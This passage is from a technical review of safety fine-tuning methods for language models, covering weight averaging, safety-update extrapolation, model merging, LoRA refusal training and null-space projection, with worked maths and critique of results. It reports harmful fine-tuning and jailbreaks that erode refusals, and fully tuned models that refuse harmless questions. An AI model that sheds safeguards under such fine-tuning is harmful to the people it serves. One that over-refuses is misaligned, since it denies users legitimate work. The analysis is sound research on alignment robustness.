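where F is a cumulative distribution function. If the classifiers share no features, the first argument is √2 times the second. If they share all of them, the two terms cancel and the advantage disappears. Lin and colleagues argue that alignment and language tasks look most alike in the low layers, where both depend on good representations of words, and that this is why averaging the input layers helps.

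The algebra of this model is itself nonlinear. Each classifier is a product of weights w and a feature selector Φ, and averaging acts on both factors:

½(w₁ + w₂)·½(Φ₁ + Φ₂) = ¼(w₁Φ₁ + w₂Φ₂ + w₁Φ₂ + w₂Φ₁).

A linear response would give only ½(w₁Φ₁ + w₂Φ₂). The cross terms, which apply one model's weights to the other model's features, are second-order effects, and they let the average use a wider set of features. The weak point is the assumption that the two models have diverse features. A tuned model starts from θ₀ and probably shares most of its features, in which case the formula predicts only a small benefit.

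### Whether averaging is optimal in Young's theory

Young describes averaging as good but not optimal. Both halves of this remark depend on which budget the averaged model is supposed to meet.

The frontier has the same shape at every scale, so if a shift δ is best for a budget B, then aδ is best for the budget aB. Averaging the original model with an optimally tuned one therefore gives a model that is optimal for a smaller budget. If the tuned model fell short of the frontier, the averaged one falls short by the same proportion.

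Averaging is suboptimal if the full budget B is still available, and then it is a long way from optimal. In the earlier example with an angle of 120° and B = 1, averaging at a = 0.5 halves the shift along the safety direction, which gives ΔS = 0.5 and ΔC = −0.25. With the whole budget and the same capability loss of 0.25, the frontier allows

ΔS = 0.125 + 0.866 × √(1 − 0.0625) ≈ 0.96.

Keeping the shift at full length and turning it slightly towards the capability direction would thus give almost twice as much safety for the same tax. In Young's theory, shortening an update is a poor way to reduce the tax compared with changing its direction. But Lin and colleagues found that shortening the finished update beat nearly all their alternatives, several of which could change its direction. None of those alternatives was designed to find Young's best direction, so the result doesn't refute the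 theory. Still, a linear theory can't explain why averaging did so well, yet Young cites that success as evidence for a wide linear regime.

### Merging a safety model with specialists

Averaging does not always produce a bonus. In *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints*, Roy, Patel and colleagues (2025) merged safety-tuned models with task-specific models. They scored safety using the share of toxic replies and the Alignment Quality Index (AQI), which measures how cleanly a model's activations separate safe from unsafe behaviour.

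Their LLaMA-3 8B results allow a check of linearity without the mixing weights. If every score is linear in the weights, a mixture of the specialists and the safety model should have moved the same fraction of the way towards the safety model on every score. The table measures this fraction from the mean of the two specialists.

| Score | Specialists' mean | Safety model | Plain average | Fraction of the way |
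|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQI | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 14% |
| Toxic replies | 25.0% | 6.1% | 22.7% | 12% |
| Instruction following | 82.8 | 74.6 | 82.0 | 9% |
| Reasoning | 79.7 | 69.2 | 78.4 | 12% |
| Helpfulness | 81.9 | 75.4 | 81.1 | 12% |

The plain average kept about an eighth of the safety model's advantage and lost about an eighth as much ability as the safety model did. This matches the straight-line trade-off that linear response predicts, with no sign that averaging improved on it. If only one of the specialists is used as the starting point, the average falls slightly above or below the line, depending on which one. If the average gave all three models equal weight, it should have moved a third of the way to the safety model under linear response. The scores would then not be linear in the weights, even though the trade-off between safety and ability was a straight line.

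Roy and colleagues' method, AlignMerge, was far above the line. Only 8.3% of its replies were toxic, 88% of the way to the safety model's rate, and its reasoning score was 79.6, almost the specialists' level. It chooses a displacement δθ from an instruction-tuned model, θ_IT, by minimising three terms. The first keeps δθ close to the displacements of the models being merged, weighting distances by a Fisher matrix G. The second penalises movement in the directions to which safety behaviour is most sensitive, found from a second Fisher matrix, F_A, computed on safety prompts. The third penalises an AQI below a set level.

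The first term by itself changes nothing. Because the same G weights every model, it cancels, and the minimum is an ordinary weighted average. The second term does the selective work. If G and F_A share their eigenvectors, with eigenvalues g and f along one of them, the averaged displacement in that direction shrinks by the factor

g/(g + λf),

where λ is the strength of the penalty. Movement in safety-sensitive directions shrinks a lot, and other movement hardly at all. This is still a linear operation on the weights, but it changes the direction of the update and so leaves the line. Taking away the second term raised toxic replies to 14.7%, and taking away the AQI penalty raised them to 13.9%.

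There are reasons not to rely on these figures. The penalty on sensitive directions pulls the merged model towards θ_IT, which gave toxic replies 18.4% of the time, and the AQI penalty stops applying once the AQI reaches θ_IT's value of 0.62. Neither penalty explains an AQI of 0.77. The method also gives more weight to better-aligned models, but favouring the safety model should have reduced reasoning ability more than it did. The results list a distance of zero between θ_IT and the models being merged, which the definition does not allow, and the reference list still contains a placeholder note. Roy and colleagues state clearly that the theory is a small-step approximation and gives no assurance outside a neighbourhood of θ_IT or for models in different low-loss basins.

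### Scaling up the safety update

Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, went past the tuned model. They trained LLaMA-2-7B with DPO on 65,600 examples of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, after which it answered none of 100 harmful prompts from AdvBench. They then decomposed the update to each weight matrix by singular value decomposition, which writes it as a sum of rank-one pieces ordered by size, and scaled up the largest pieces:

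W = W₀ + ΔW + e·Proj_k(ΔW).

Here Proj_k keeps the k largest pieces. Since e is added to the tuned model, those pieces end up at a = 1 + e, while the rest of the update stays at a = 1. For this model, Perin and colleagues chose k = 6, the smallest number of pieces that could reproduce the tuned model's refusals without the others. They set e = 1.25, which puts those six pieces at a = 2.25.

Extrapolation was meant to make refusal survive later fine-tuning. It reduced attack success from 11% to 0% after training on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, from 32% to 9% after training on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and from 63% to 9% after training on 100 harmful examples. Accuracy on GSM8K was 37.1% without extrapolation and 36.5% with it.

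The effect on Alpaca was much weaker in the other models tested. Attack success fell from 69% to 56% for LLaMA-2-7B tuned on 22,500 preference examples, from 80% to 77% for one version of Mistral-7B, and from 69% to 66% for another. The measurements are also noisy. Attack success for the main model after GSM8K training is 11% in one table and 15% in another.

The extrapolated update was not much longer than the original. The ten largest pieces made up 0.387 of the update's length in the Frobenius norm (the Euclidean norm applied to a matrix), or about 15% of its squared length. Scaling those ten pieces to a = 2.25 would make the whole update about √(0.85 + 0.15 × 2.25²) ≈ 1.27 times as long, and scaling only six would lengthen it less. Perin and colleagues also mapped attack success along the extrapolation direction, up to a distance of 10 either way from the tuned model, because models broke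 at larger distances. If a typical weight had size 0.02, the 7 billion weights would form a vector of length 1,700, and a distance of 10 would be 0.6% of that length. Without a measured curvature, it is unclear whether even a move this small was inside the local regime.

A linear response could explain the basic result. Suppose a model refuses a prompt when its refusal logit is positive, and that tuning raised this logit from −2 to +2. With a linear response, the logit is +7 at a = 2.25. If later fine-tuning lowers it by 5, the ordinary tuned model ends at −3 and complies, while the extrapolated one ends at +2 and still refuses. Attack success was zero for both models before the fine-tuning, so it did not reveal the extrapolated model's extra margin.

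Perin and colleagues explain the result differently. On their map, the tuned model lies in a narrow valley of low attack success, and extrapolation moves it to a wide flat area similar to the "safety basin" described in other work. But a linearly growing logit would produce the same map, because attack success stays at zero however large the margin becomes. They also argue that fine-tuning counteracts the largest components of the safety update, because the share of the combined update's length in those directions fell from 0.387 to 0.218 after GSM8K training. But fine-tuning could produce this drop without changing those directions, if its update were at right angles to them and 1.5 times as long as the safety update.

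### Where extrapolation stops working

The simple linear account predicts that increasing a always leaves more margin. Perin and colleagues tested this by varying a and k, then training each model on ten examples meant to make it absolutely obedient. The table gives attack success after this training, in percent, averaged over three runs. Without extrapolation, attack success was 84.3%.

| a | 6 pieces | 100 pieces | 500 pieces | Whole update |
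|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 97.6 | 77.0 | 69.3 | 51.0 |
| 1.75 | 93.6 | 54.6 | 49.6 | 85.7 |
| 2 | 46.7 | 7.3 | 58.0 | 84.7 |
| 2.25 | 42.3 | 37.6 | 68.3 | broken |

The benefit reverses in several places. With the whole update scaled, a = 1.5 helped but a = 1.75 did not. With 100 pieces, a = 2 was much better than a = 2.25, and with six pieces, a = 1.5 was worse than no extrapolation. Some of the averages come from widely varying runs. For example, the three runs that averaged 42.3% gave 12%, 38% and 77%. Random variation is a less convincing explanation for the reversals, though, because in each one the results of the two sets of runs do not overlap.

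A constant margin minus a constant loss can't produce this pattern, but the loss need not be constant. Each model started the obedience training from a different point, so the same ten examples produced different gradients. The reversals are therefore evidence against a linear response of the whole procedure, extrapolation plus fine-tuning, but they don't show whether the response to extrapolation alone is linear.

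Quality fell before any fine-tuning. The tuned model's judged helpfulness was 2.08 on a scale from 1 to 5. Scaling six pieces reduced it to 1.79 at a = 2.25 and 1.63 at a = 2.5, where replies turned into nonsense. Scaling the whole update reduced it to 1.60 at a = 2 and 1.53 at a = 2.25, where replies also became nonsense. Perin and colleagues had to stop at a = 1.5 for the same reason with the version of Mistral-7B tuned on 65,600 examples.

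The rate at which helpfulness fell gives a rough idea of the curvature. With six pieces scaled, it fell by about 0.23 per unit of a up to a = 2.25 and by 0.64 per unit between 2.25 and 2.5, an accelerating loss that curvature in the tax would produce. With the whole update scaled, the fall slowed from 0.48 to 0.28 per unit, perhaps because the score was approaching its floor of 1. The length of the update is a poor guide to when the model breaks. Scaling the whole update to a = 2.25 made it 2.25 times as long, while scaling six pieces to a = 2.5 made the update at most about a third longer, and both broke the model.

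Measuring attack success would not have revealed the breakdown. A reply counts as a successful attack only if the judge gives it the highest harmfulness score, so gibberish counts as safe. Even the extrapolated model that Perin and colleagues used, at a = 2.25, tended to answer harmful requests with just "No" or "None".

### How a safety update might act inside a layer

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) offer an account of what safety tuning changes, which has consequences for scaling. They trained small transformers on artificial instructions that each combined a task with an object, so that neither alone determined whether the instruction was safe. Where possible, they repeated the analysis on Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and the chat versions of both. They conclude that safety tuning makes small changes to the feed-forward layers' weights, which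 push unsafe inputs towards the null space of those weights (the inputs that a layer maps to zero) and leave safe inputs largely unaffected.

In the simplest version of this account, the update cancels a share c of a layer's response to an unsafe input x, so ΔWx = −cWx. At position a on the line the layer then produces

(W + aΔW)x = (1 − ac)Wx.

If c = 0.4, the tuned model retains 60% of the original response. The response vanishes at a = 2.5 and has the opposite sign beyond that. The layer's output is exactly linear in a, but its size shrinks and then grows again. Safety could therefore improve up to some point past the tuned model and then get worse, without any curvature in the layer.

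For safe inputs, ΔWx is close to zero and aΔWx stays small at moderate a, so scaling should reduce ability only slightly. The extrapolated LLaMA-2-7B lost 14% of its helpfulness score, which suggests that its update was less selective and affected safe inputs more. Perin and colleagues tuned a model with no earlier instruction training on data about both helpfulness and harm, so the update also had to change its replies to ordinary requests.

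## Safety tuning with low-rank updates

Averaging and extrapolation change the length of an update after training, while LoRA restricts which updates training can reach.

### What a rank limit restricts

Any rank-r update to a weight matrix is a sum of r pieces,

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ,

where the u's are perpendicular unit vectors and so are the v's. On an input x, it changes the layer's output by

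ΔWx = σ₁(v₁·x)u₁ + … + σᵣ(vᵣ·x)uᵣ.

A rank-8 update therefore responds to only eight directions of the input and moves the output in only eight directions. In a layer that takes 4,096 numbers, for example, the update has no effect on an input perpendicular to all eight v's. The rank limit doesn't restrict the singular values σ, so the update can be any length.

For a given length (Frobenius norm), a low-rank update is stronger in the few directions it uses. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, taught refusal to a model with 14 billion weights by full tuning, which trains every weight. In most layers, the update had a stable rank of around 40 to 100. Stable rank is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm, so the spectral norm was between a sixth and a tenth of the Frobenius norm. The two norms are equal for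 a rank-one update, so a rank-one update of the same length would have a maximum stretch six to ten times that of the full update. Under a worst-case guarantee stated in the spectral norm, the LoRA update would count as the larger change.

### Larger weight changes with smaller side effects

*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared LoRA with full tuning on chat models that already refused some harmful requests. The training data were about 4,000 jailbreak prompts (prompts worded to get around a model's refusals), each paired with a safe reply. The table gives attack success on a separate set of jailbreaks (WildJailbreak), chat quality out of 10 (MT-Bench), and the percentage of correct answers on a multiple-choice knowledge test (MMLU) and a mathematics test (MATH-500).

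| Model | Version | Attack success (%) | Chat quality | Knowledge | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 40.05 | 7.65 | 70.4 | 71.2 |
| | Full tuning | 0.05 | 6.64 | 67.2 | 60.4 |
| | LoRA | 7.80 | 7.64 | 69.5 | 70.2 |
| Llama3.1-8B | Original | 18.30 | 7.43 | 54.5 | 45.8 |
| | Full tuning | 0.05 | 6.06 | 9.3 | 32.6 |
| | LoRA | 0.45 | 7.31 | 53.5 | 45.6 |
| Mistral-7B | Original | 56.70 | 6.55 | 56.8 | 10.0 |
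| | Full tuning | 0.00 | 3.08 | 6.3 | 0.4 |
| | LoRA | 7.15 | 6.20 | 53.4 | 12.6 |

The Llama comparison is the cleanest, because both methods reduced attack success almost to zero. For the other two models, LoRA left 7 to 8% of attacks successful, so part of its advantage may come from changing refusals less. Full tuning might also have done less damage if it had been stopped at the same attack success rate.

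The knowledge scores exaggerate the damage from full tuning. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, yet two of the fully tuned models scored below 10%. The test counts a reply as correct only if its final answer starts with the right letter, and Mou and colleagues found on inspection that these models often refused harmless questions. Full tuning with DPO on the same safety data supports this explanation, since it reduced Llama's knowledge score to 11.8 but left its mathematics score unchanged at 45.8. Refusing harmless questions still makes a model worse, but a modest shift in the refusal logit can cause a drop this large.

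Mou and colleagues also measured the Frobenius norm of each weight change in the Qwen and Llama models. In most layers, LoRA produced larger changes than full tuning, but its learning rate was ten times as high, so low rank may not be the cause. Among the fully tuned models, the size of the change did not predict damage. Adding 12,000 general examples to the safety data made the update much larger, yet Llama's mathematics score was 42.0 with them and 32.6 without. Without the norms of the original weight matrices, these measurements don't show how large the changes were relative to the weights.

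The activations changed differently from the weights. Mou and colleagues recorded last-token activations in every layer for 400 benign and jailbreak prompts, before and after tuning. Refusal training with LoRA changed the activations less than full tuning did on benign prompts, but more on jailbreaks.

The formula for ΔWx shows how a larger weight change can have a smaller effect. An update with σ = 2 moves the output by 0.02 when v·x = 0.01, while an update with σ = 1 moves it by 0.3 when v·x = 0.3. The first update is twice as large but moves the output a fifteenth as far. The layer's output is exactly linear in the update in both cases, so Mou and colleagues' finding can be explained without nonlinearity.

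It does mean that distance in weights is a poor measure of harm, even within a linear theory. The mean squared change in a layer's output is

trace(ΔW·C·ΔWᵀ),

where C is the average of xxᵀ over the inputs. This quantity depends on the inputs as well as the weights, and it can be small for benign prompts while it is large for jailbreaks. A radius of the kind that Yang and colleagues or Scrivens derived ignores C and treats all updates of one length alike.

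Young's budget avoids this problem because it limits the shift in activations. But Young also replaces the shifts on different inputs with their mean, and LoRA's advantage here is that its shift varies between inputs. The mean would depend on how many of the prompts were harmful.

### A random subspace and a trained one

To explain their result, Mou and colleagues propose that LoRA puts safety into a subspace nearly orthogonal to the one the model already uses. They took the eight input directions v with the largest singular values from each update and from the original matrix. The largest inner product between the two sets was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and generally above 0.4 for full tuning.

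Young reaches a similar conclusion without any training, and estimates that a random rank-8 update in 4,096 dimensions overlaps with about 0.2% of a capability direction. This is 8/4,096, the expected squared length of a unit vector's projection onto a random eight-dimensional subspace. The projection's length is about 4.4% of the vector's, so a shift of length 1 inside the subspace could change the capability by up to 0.044, and a shift of length 10 by up to 0.44.

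The estimate assumes that the subspace used in training is independent of the capability. Under that assumption, low rank improves only the worst case. The most damaging shift available has a squared overlap with the capability direction of 100% for a full-rank update and 0.2% for a rank-8 update. A typical random shift has a squared overlap of 1/4,096 for either update.

Mou and colleagues' similarity scores suggest that trained LoRA updates are close to random by this measure. Llama3.1-8B has 224 weight matrices in its attention and feed-forward layers, and most take 4,096 inputs. If the eight directions of every update were random, the largest of the 224 × 64 inner products would be about 0.06, which is not far below LoRA's highest scores.

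However, the strongest directions of a weight matrix are not the same as capability directions. Orthogonality to the top eight guarantees only that the update does not act on the part of an input that lies along them. The original matrix also acts on thousands of other directions, so the update can still act on inputs that mathematics depends on.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested the explanation more directly. They compared LoRA and full tuning by a different measure, the share of each update that lies along the 16 strongest directions of the original matrix. LoRA's share was lower in most parts of the model, though sometimes only slightly. They then removed from a finished LoRA update everything along the 64 strongest input and output directions. Safety fell, so they scaled up the remainder by a factor of up to 1.25 to compensate. The trade-off between safety and reasoning improved on a mathematics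 test and a science test, but it improved only slightly on one coding test and worsened slightly on another. If overlap with the strongest directions caused most of the damage, removing it should have helped more consistently.

Low rank cannot fully explain why safety tuning has small side effects. Mou and colleagues also trained one LoRA update on 4,000 finance questions and another on 4,000 code examples. Both harmed some general abilities more than the safety update did, and both overlapped more with the model's main directions.

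### Refusal in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. Huang and colleagues, in *Safety Tax* (2025), found that teaching such models to refuse harmful requests can substantially reduce their reasoning ability. Xue and Mirzasoleiman used the same training method and data to compare full tuning with LoRA on three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7, 8 and 14 billion weights. They tested reasoning on competition mathematics (AIME 2024), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and coding.

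Full tuning made the models much safer but reduced their reasoning scores. A rank-one LoRA update to the feed-forward layers gave comparable safety and kept reasoning close to its original level. The 14B model scored slightly lower on coding and the 8B model slightly lower on AIME, while the 7B model improved across the tests. The safety test in the main comparison consisted of 310 plainly harmful requests, with no jailbreaks, so it was easier than the one Mou and colleagues used.

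Some of the reasoning loss under full tuning again comes from models refusing to answer. Each refusal in the training data follows a single sentence of thought stating that the question should not be answered. Xue and Mirzasoleiman note that the fully tuned models often refused coding questions. An earlier version of the coding tests hid these refusals by starting each reply with a phrase that introduced a Python script. They removed the phrase because it forced the fully tuned models to write code and made the LoRA models skip their reasoning.

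They then looked for the smallest update that would work. In the 14B model, rank one gave a better trade-off than higher ranks on AIME, and one at or near the best on GPQA. Changing only the up-projection, one of the three matrices in each feed-forward layer, worked at least about as well as changing all three. Also limiting the update to the middle 16 of the 48 layers made the results little or no worse. Such an update has about 300,000 trainable numbers, compared with the model's 14 billion weights.

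Changing the rank also changes the scale of the update, because LoRA multiplies the product BA by c/r, where c is a constant set by the experimenter. Xue and Mirzasoleiman list c = 16. If they used that value at every rank, the multiplier was 16 at rank one and 4 at rank four. Rank one may have done well partly because the larger multiplier helped the model learn to refuse faster. If so, the result is weaker evidence about how many directions refusal needs.

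### What too high a rank should do

Xue and Mirzasoleiman also offer a theory of why LoRA spares old abilities, based on linear regression. The model is a matrix W that starts at Θ_old, the perfect solution to an old task, and then trains on a new task with the perfect solution Θ_new. The two tasks depend on perpendicular sets of input directions. Inputs for the new task have strength s along its own directions and a little noise, of strength ε, along all the others. The training loss is then

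s²‖P(W − Θ_new)‖² + ε²‖(I − P)W‖²,

where P keeps only the new task's directions. The second term vanishes only if W ignores the noise, and to ignore it W has to lose Θ_old. Full tuning, if it runs to the end, erases the old task completely.

A rank-r update has only r directions to spend. Under the theory's assumptions, it spends as many as the new task needs, r_new, on learning that task. Any left over go to erasing the strongest parts of Θ_old. If C is the old-task loss of a model that has forgotten everything, the loss after LoRA is at most about

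C(r − r_new)/D,

where D is the stable rank of Θ_old. Seven surplus directions can cost up to 7% of C when D is 100, and up to 70% when D is 10. With a rank below r_new, the update can learn the new task only in part, and the further the rank falls short of what the task needs, the less it can learn. LoRA should therefore work best when the new behaviour is simple and the ability to be preserved is complex.

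The theory's explanation of forgetting depends on very long training. If the signal is 100 times as strong as the noise, gradient descent erases the old task 10,000 times more slowly than it learns the new one. By the time the error in the new task's weights has fallen by 90%, Θ_old has shrunk by only about 0.02%, so full tuning would also preserve the old task if it stopped there. The real models lost reasoning ability within five passes through the data, so something other than this slow erasure probably caused the loss.

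When Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, which had no reasoning training, LoRA no longer gave a good trade-off. They attribute this to instruction following being simpler than reasoning and so having a lower D. But they did not measure D, and the model was also much smaller than the others. LoRA worked well on Mou and colleagues' models, which had 7 to 14 billion weights and no reasoning training either. Model size or the choice of tests may therefore explain the failure better than the lack of reasoning training.

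Mou and colleagues found that very high ranks weakened the safety gain and very low ranks did relatively more harm to general ability. The theory predicts instead that high ranks harm ability and low ranks teach safety incompletely. The differences were slight, and they would make sense if the scale of the update mattered more than the number of directions, since Mou and colleagues also list c = 16, and a fixed c gives higher ranks a smaller multiplier.

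All of this theory concerns a model whose outputs are linear in its weights, however far the weights move from their starting values. In such a model, LoRA can preserve an old task perfectly after an update of any length. This is one way, though not the only one, for a low-rank update to succeed far from the starting weights.

### Training outside the linear regime

Older guarantees that LoRA training avoids poor local minima hold only where the network follows its first-order expansion. Kim, Kim and Ryu (2025), in *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum*, drop that assumption. They assume instead that the best possible update has low rank and that, within some distance of it, the loss has positive, bounded curvature along low-rank directions. If the largest such curvature is less than twice the smallest, every point in this region where training could settle is a global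 minimum. If the ratio is larger, which they expect in most practical cases, training could also settle at a poor solution, which would use the full rank LoRA allows and lie far from the best one.

Such a failure would be easy to notice, which is why they use the phrase "fails loudly". They argue that it is also unlikely, because LoRA starts from an update of zero and because weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, favours low rank. In a test with RoBERTa-base, a small language model, on sentiment classification, training ended at a solution with high rank, large norm and poor accuracy when it started from a large random update, but not when it started from zero or from smaller random updates.

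The curvature assumption holds less well as the rank grows. Kim and colleagues estimated κ at about 8 for rank 8, 19 for rank 16 and 321 for rank 32. At rank 64, the smallest curvature was negative, so the theorem no longer applied. These estimates come from 1,000 random samples at each rank, which probably missed the most extreme directions, so the true values of κ may be higher.

Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape*, prove that a high enough rank removes the poor solutions altogether. Their result covers a single adapted matrix trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models. They state the condition in terms of δ = (κ − 1)/(κ + 1), but it simplifies to

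r/r⋆ > (κ − 1)².

At κ = 2 any rank above r⋆ is enough, which fits the earlier theorem. At κ = 8 the rank must be more than 49 times r⋆. Kim and colleagues' estimates would not meet this condition at any rank they measured. At rank 8, for example, r/r⋆ can be at most 8. The comparison is rough because the two papers define curvature slightly differently, but it shows that raising the rank helps only if κ does not rise too quickly with it.

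Zhang and colleagues also split the curvature of the loss into two parts. The first would remain if the model's logits were linear in the weight change, and the second comes from the curvature of the logits. The guarantee still holds when the second part is nonzero, provided it stays smaller than a lower bound on the first. The logits can therefore be nonlinear in the weight change without the loss having poor minima.

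For safety tuning, these theorems explain only why training would reach a low loss on the tuning data, not whether the model would keep its other abilities. If the data contain only refusals, a model that refuses every request can have a very low loss. Several of Mou and colleagues' fully tuned models came close to this. Attacks on them almost never succeeded, but they also refused harmless questions.

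### New dominant directions

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, dispute that low-rank updates leave the original model mostly unchanged. They compared the singular vectors of weight matrices before and after tuning. Full tuning slightly adjusted the existing vectors, whereas LoRA added new ones with large singular values, which they call intruder dimensions. A singular vector of the tuned matrix counts as an intruder if its cosine similarity with every singular vector of the original matrix is below a chosen threshold.

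In LLaMA2-7B tuned on code or mathematics, intruders appeared among the ten largest singular vectors at ranks up to at least 256, but the mathematics model had none there at rank 2,048. Full tuning almost never produced them. An intruder among the top ten is also evidence of a large update, because the original matrix usually acts only moderately on a direction unlike any of its own singular vectors, so most of the large singular value must come from the update.

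The intruder dimensions contributed to forgetting. When Shuttleworth and colleagues reduced the singular values of these dimensions after training, the models became much better at predicting text like their original training data, with minimal loss on the new task. Perin and colleagues' extrapolation did the reverse by enlarging the main components of a safety update. The effect of shrinking the singular values also suggests a nonlinear response, since the new skill and the forgetting did not shrink in proportion.

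This is in tension with the view of Mou and colleagues that LoRA does little harm because its directions are dissimilar to the original ones. Similarity between singular vectors cannot settle the question, because a new direction disturbs only inputs that have a component along it. An update that teaches mathematics or code has to act on ordinary prompts, whereas a refusal update can act mainly on harmful ones, as the activations in Mou and colleagues' experiment indicate. Shuttleworth and colleagues found intruders in models trained on mathematics, code, instruction following or text classification, so the damage may be smaller for refusal.

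Their own results also limit the objection. LoRA usually forgot less than full tuning, even when both reached the same accuracy on the new task. But some settings of the learning rate and the constant c made LoRA forget more than full tuning at nearly the same accuracy, so a low rank did not protect against a badly scaled update. For each setting, the models that generalised best had the fewest intruders.

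Shuttleworth and colleagues expect intruders to accumulate when a model learns several tasks in turn, and found that LoRA models tended to do worse when trained this way. Mou and colleagues ran a comparable test for safety, adding new types of jailbreak in three rounds of LoRA training. For Llama3.1-8B, the attack success rate fell from 18.3% to 10.8%, then 5.75%, then 1.5%. Any accumulated damage was small after three rounds. Chat quality ended at 7.16, compared with 7.43 originally and 7.31 after a single round on all the data, and the knowledge score lost less than one point.

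## Projecting safety updates away from other abilities

LoRA limits how many directions an update can use, but training still determines which ones. Projection methods identify in advance which weight changes would disturb other abilities and remove those changes from every safety gradient. NSPO identifies them from the model's activations, while orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment (OGPSA), the method in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, uses the gradients of other tasks. Only the activation-based approach can, in principle, protect other abilities against a large update.

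### How NSPO builds its projection

Niu and colleagues built the matrix K of reference activations by running 1,000 sampled examples of common-sense instructions, mathematics problems and programming tasks through the untuned model. K has one column per token, so they decomposed the much smaller KKᵀ, which has the same null space. They did this once for each weight matrix, before training.

Training uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm in which the model generates several answers to each prompt and learns to favour those that score above the group's average. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 4, scores the answers. The prompts, about 11,000 in total, come from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset.

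Niu and colleagues prove that projection never lengthens a gradient. They also prove that a small enough step along the projected gradient GP, where G is the original gradient and P = ÛÛᵀ, does not worsen the safety objective, because the inner product of G and GP equals ‖GÛ‖², which can't be negative. This second result is first-order and doesn't specify how small the step must be. It also holds trivially if projection removes the whole gradient. NSPO's guarantee for safety is therefore local, but its guarantee for other abilities, ΔK = 0, need not be.

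### An exact projection works at any distance

A two-layer network with three weights shows why:

y = c·ReLU(ax₁ + bx₂),

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Let a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1 at the start, and let (1, 0) be the only reference input. The first layer receives (1, 0), so ΔK = 0 fixes a but leaves b free. The second layer receives the number 1, so the same condition fixes c. However far b moves, the first layer still outputs 1 on the reference input, the second layer still receives the activation that K recorded, and y is still 1. On the input (0, 1), meanwhile, y can rise from 0 to any positive b, so the network can learn something new.

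Induction extends this to any number of layers. If all layers up to some point give the same outputs on the reference inputs as before tuning, the next layer receives the activations stored in K. Its weight change maps them to zero, so its output is also the same. Attention and other nonlinear steps also give the same outputs, because they are fixed functions of unchanged inputs. The argument holds for updates of any size, but it requires all parameters outside the projected matrices, such as normalisation scales, to stay fixed.

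### Protecting losses to first order

OGPSA starts from two reference sets, one of 200 helpful answers and one of 200 truthful answers. It computes the gradient of the average loss on a batch from each, makes the two gradients perpendicular and of unit length, and puts them in a matrix U. From each safety gradient g it then subtracts the part that lies along them:

g̃ = g − U(Uᵀg).

The paper proves that −g̃ reduces the safety loss fastest among the directions that leave both reference losses unchanged to first order. It also states that this guarantee is local and covers only the chosen losses, not abilities in general.

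In the three-weight network, the gradient of y on the reference input is (1, 0, 1) with respect to (a, b, c). A move of (t, 0, −t) is perpendicular to it, so a method that protects this gradient would allow the move. The output becomes

(1 + t)(1 − t) = 1 − t².

At t = 0.1 the output is 0.99, but at t = 1 it is 0. NSPO would block the move at any size because it changes a and c.

The activation condition is much stricter than OGPSA's. It applies to every stored token in every projected matrix, whereas OGPSA excludes only two directions out of 7 or 8 billion. OGPSA also protects only average losses, so the loss may rise on some reference examples as long as it falls equally on others.

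### Where NSPO stops being exact

NSPO could rarely use an exact null space. A typical layer in an 8-billion-weight model takes 4,096 numbers, and 1,000 examples contain many more tokens than that. If their activations span all 4,096 dimensions, only an update of zero satisfies ΔK = 0. NSPO therefore relies on its eigenvalue cutoff of 0.0005, which guarantees only that

‖ΔK‖ ≤ √0.0005·‖Δ‖ ≈ 0.022‖Δ‖

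in the Frobenius norm, so the disturbance can grow with the update.

Errors also build up from layer to layer. In a two-layer ReLU network whose updates both have length s, the outputs on the reference inputs can change by up to

0.022s(‖W₂‖ + 1 + s),

where ‖W₂‖ is the spectral norm of the second layer's original weights. The s² term arises because the second layer no longer receives the activations in K, and nothing stops its update from acting on the difference. Approximate projection therefore has a limited range, although the range may be long when the leak is small.

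The optimiser can also cause a projected safety update to affect other abilities. Niu and colleagues' derivation assumes plain gradient descent, and they do not name the optimiser they used. Adam, the usual choice for language models, rescales the step for each weight separately. For example, a projected gradient row of (1, −0.1) has a product of zero with a reference activation of (0.1, 1). Adam's first step is roughly proportional to (1, −1), whose product with the activation is −0.9. Projecting the finished step instead of the gradient would avoid this.

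Even a perfect projection protects only the reference inputs. In the three-weight network, the input (1, 0.1) is close to the reference input, but its output becomes 1 + 0.1b, which can grow without limit. For a language model, the guarantee also covers only the stored tokens. If K contained only the tokens of a question, the probabilities for the first token of the answer would stay the same, but those for later tokens could change.

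Experiments on image classifiers suggest that such leaks matter. *Balancing Stability and Plasticity through Advanced Null Space in Continual Learning* (2022) reports that Adam-NSCL, an earlier activation-based method, lost 3.0, 3.7 and 7.2 percentage points of accuracy on earlier tasks in three benchmarks. *LibContinual* (2025), a paper on software for models that learn tasks in sequence, describes Adam-NSCL as strictly avoiding interference with earlier features, but elastic weight consolidation, which only penalises changes to important weights, lost about as much accuracy (2.8, 3.7 and 6.7 points).

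### What NSPO preserved

Niu and colleagues tuned two chat models and averaged the results over three runs. The table's first two rows give attack success, where lower is better, and the other rows give ability scores. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Llama3-8B, before | After NSPO | Qwen2.5-7B, before | After NSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 7.50 | 0.18 | 13.83 | 0.50 |
| SORRY-Bench | 34.15 | 16.81 | 41.88 | 19.54 |
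| Knowledge (MMLU) | 63.79 | 63.64 | 71.71 | 71.74 |
| Instructions (AlpacaEval) | 96.15 | 93.23 | 94.35 | 94.33 |
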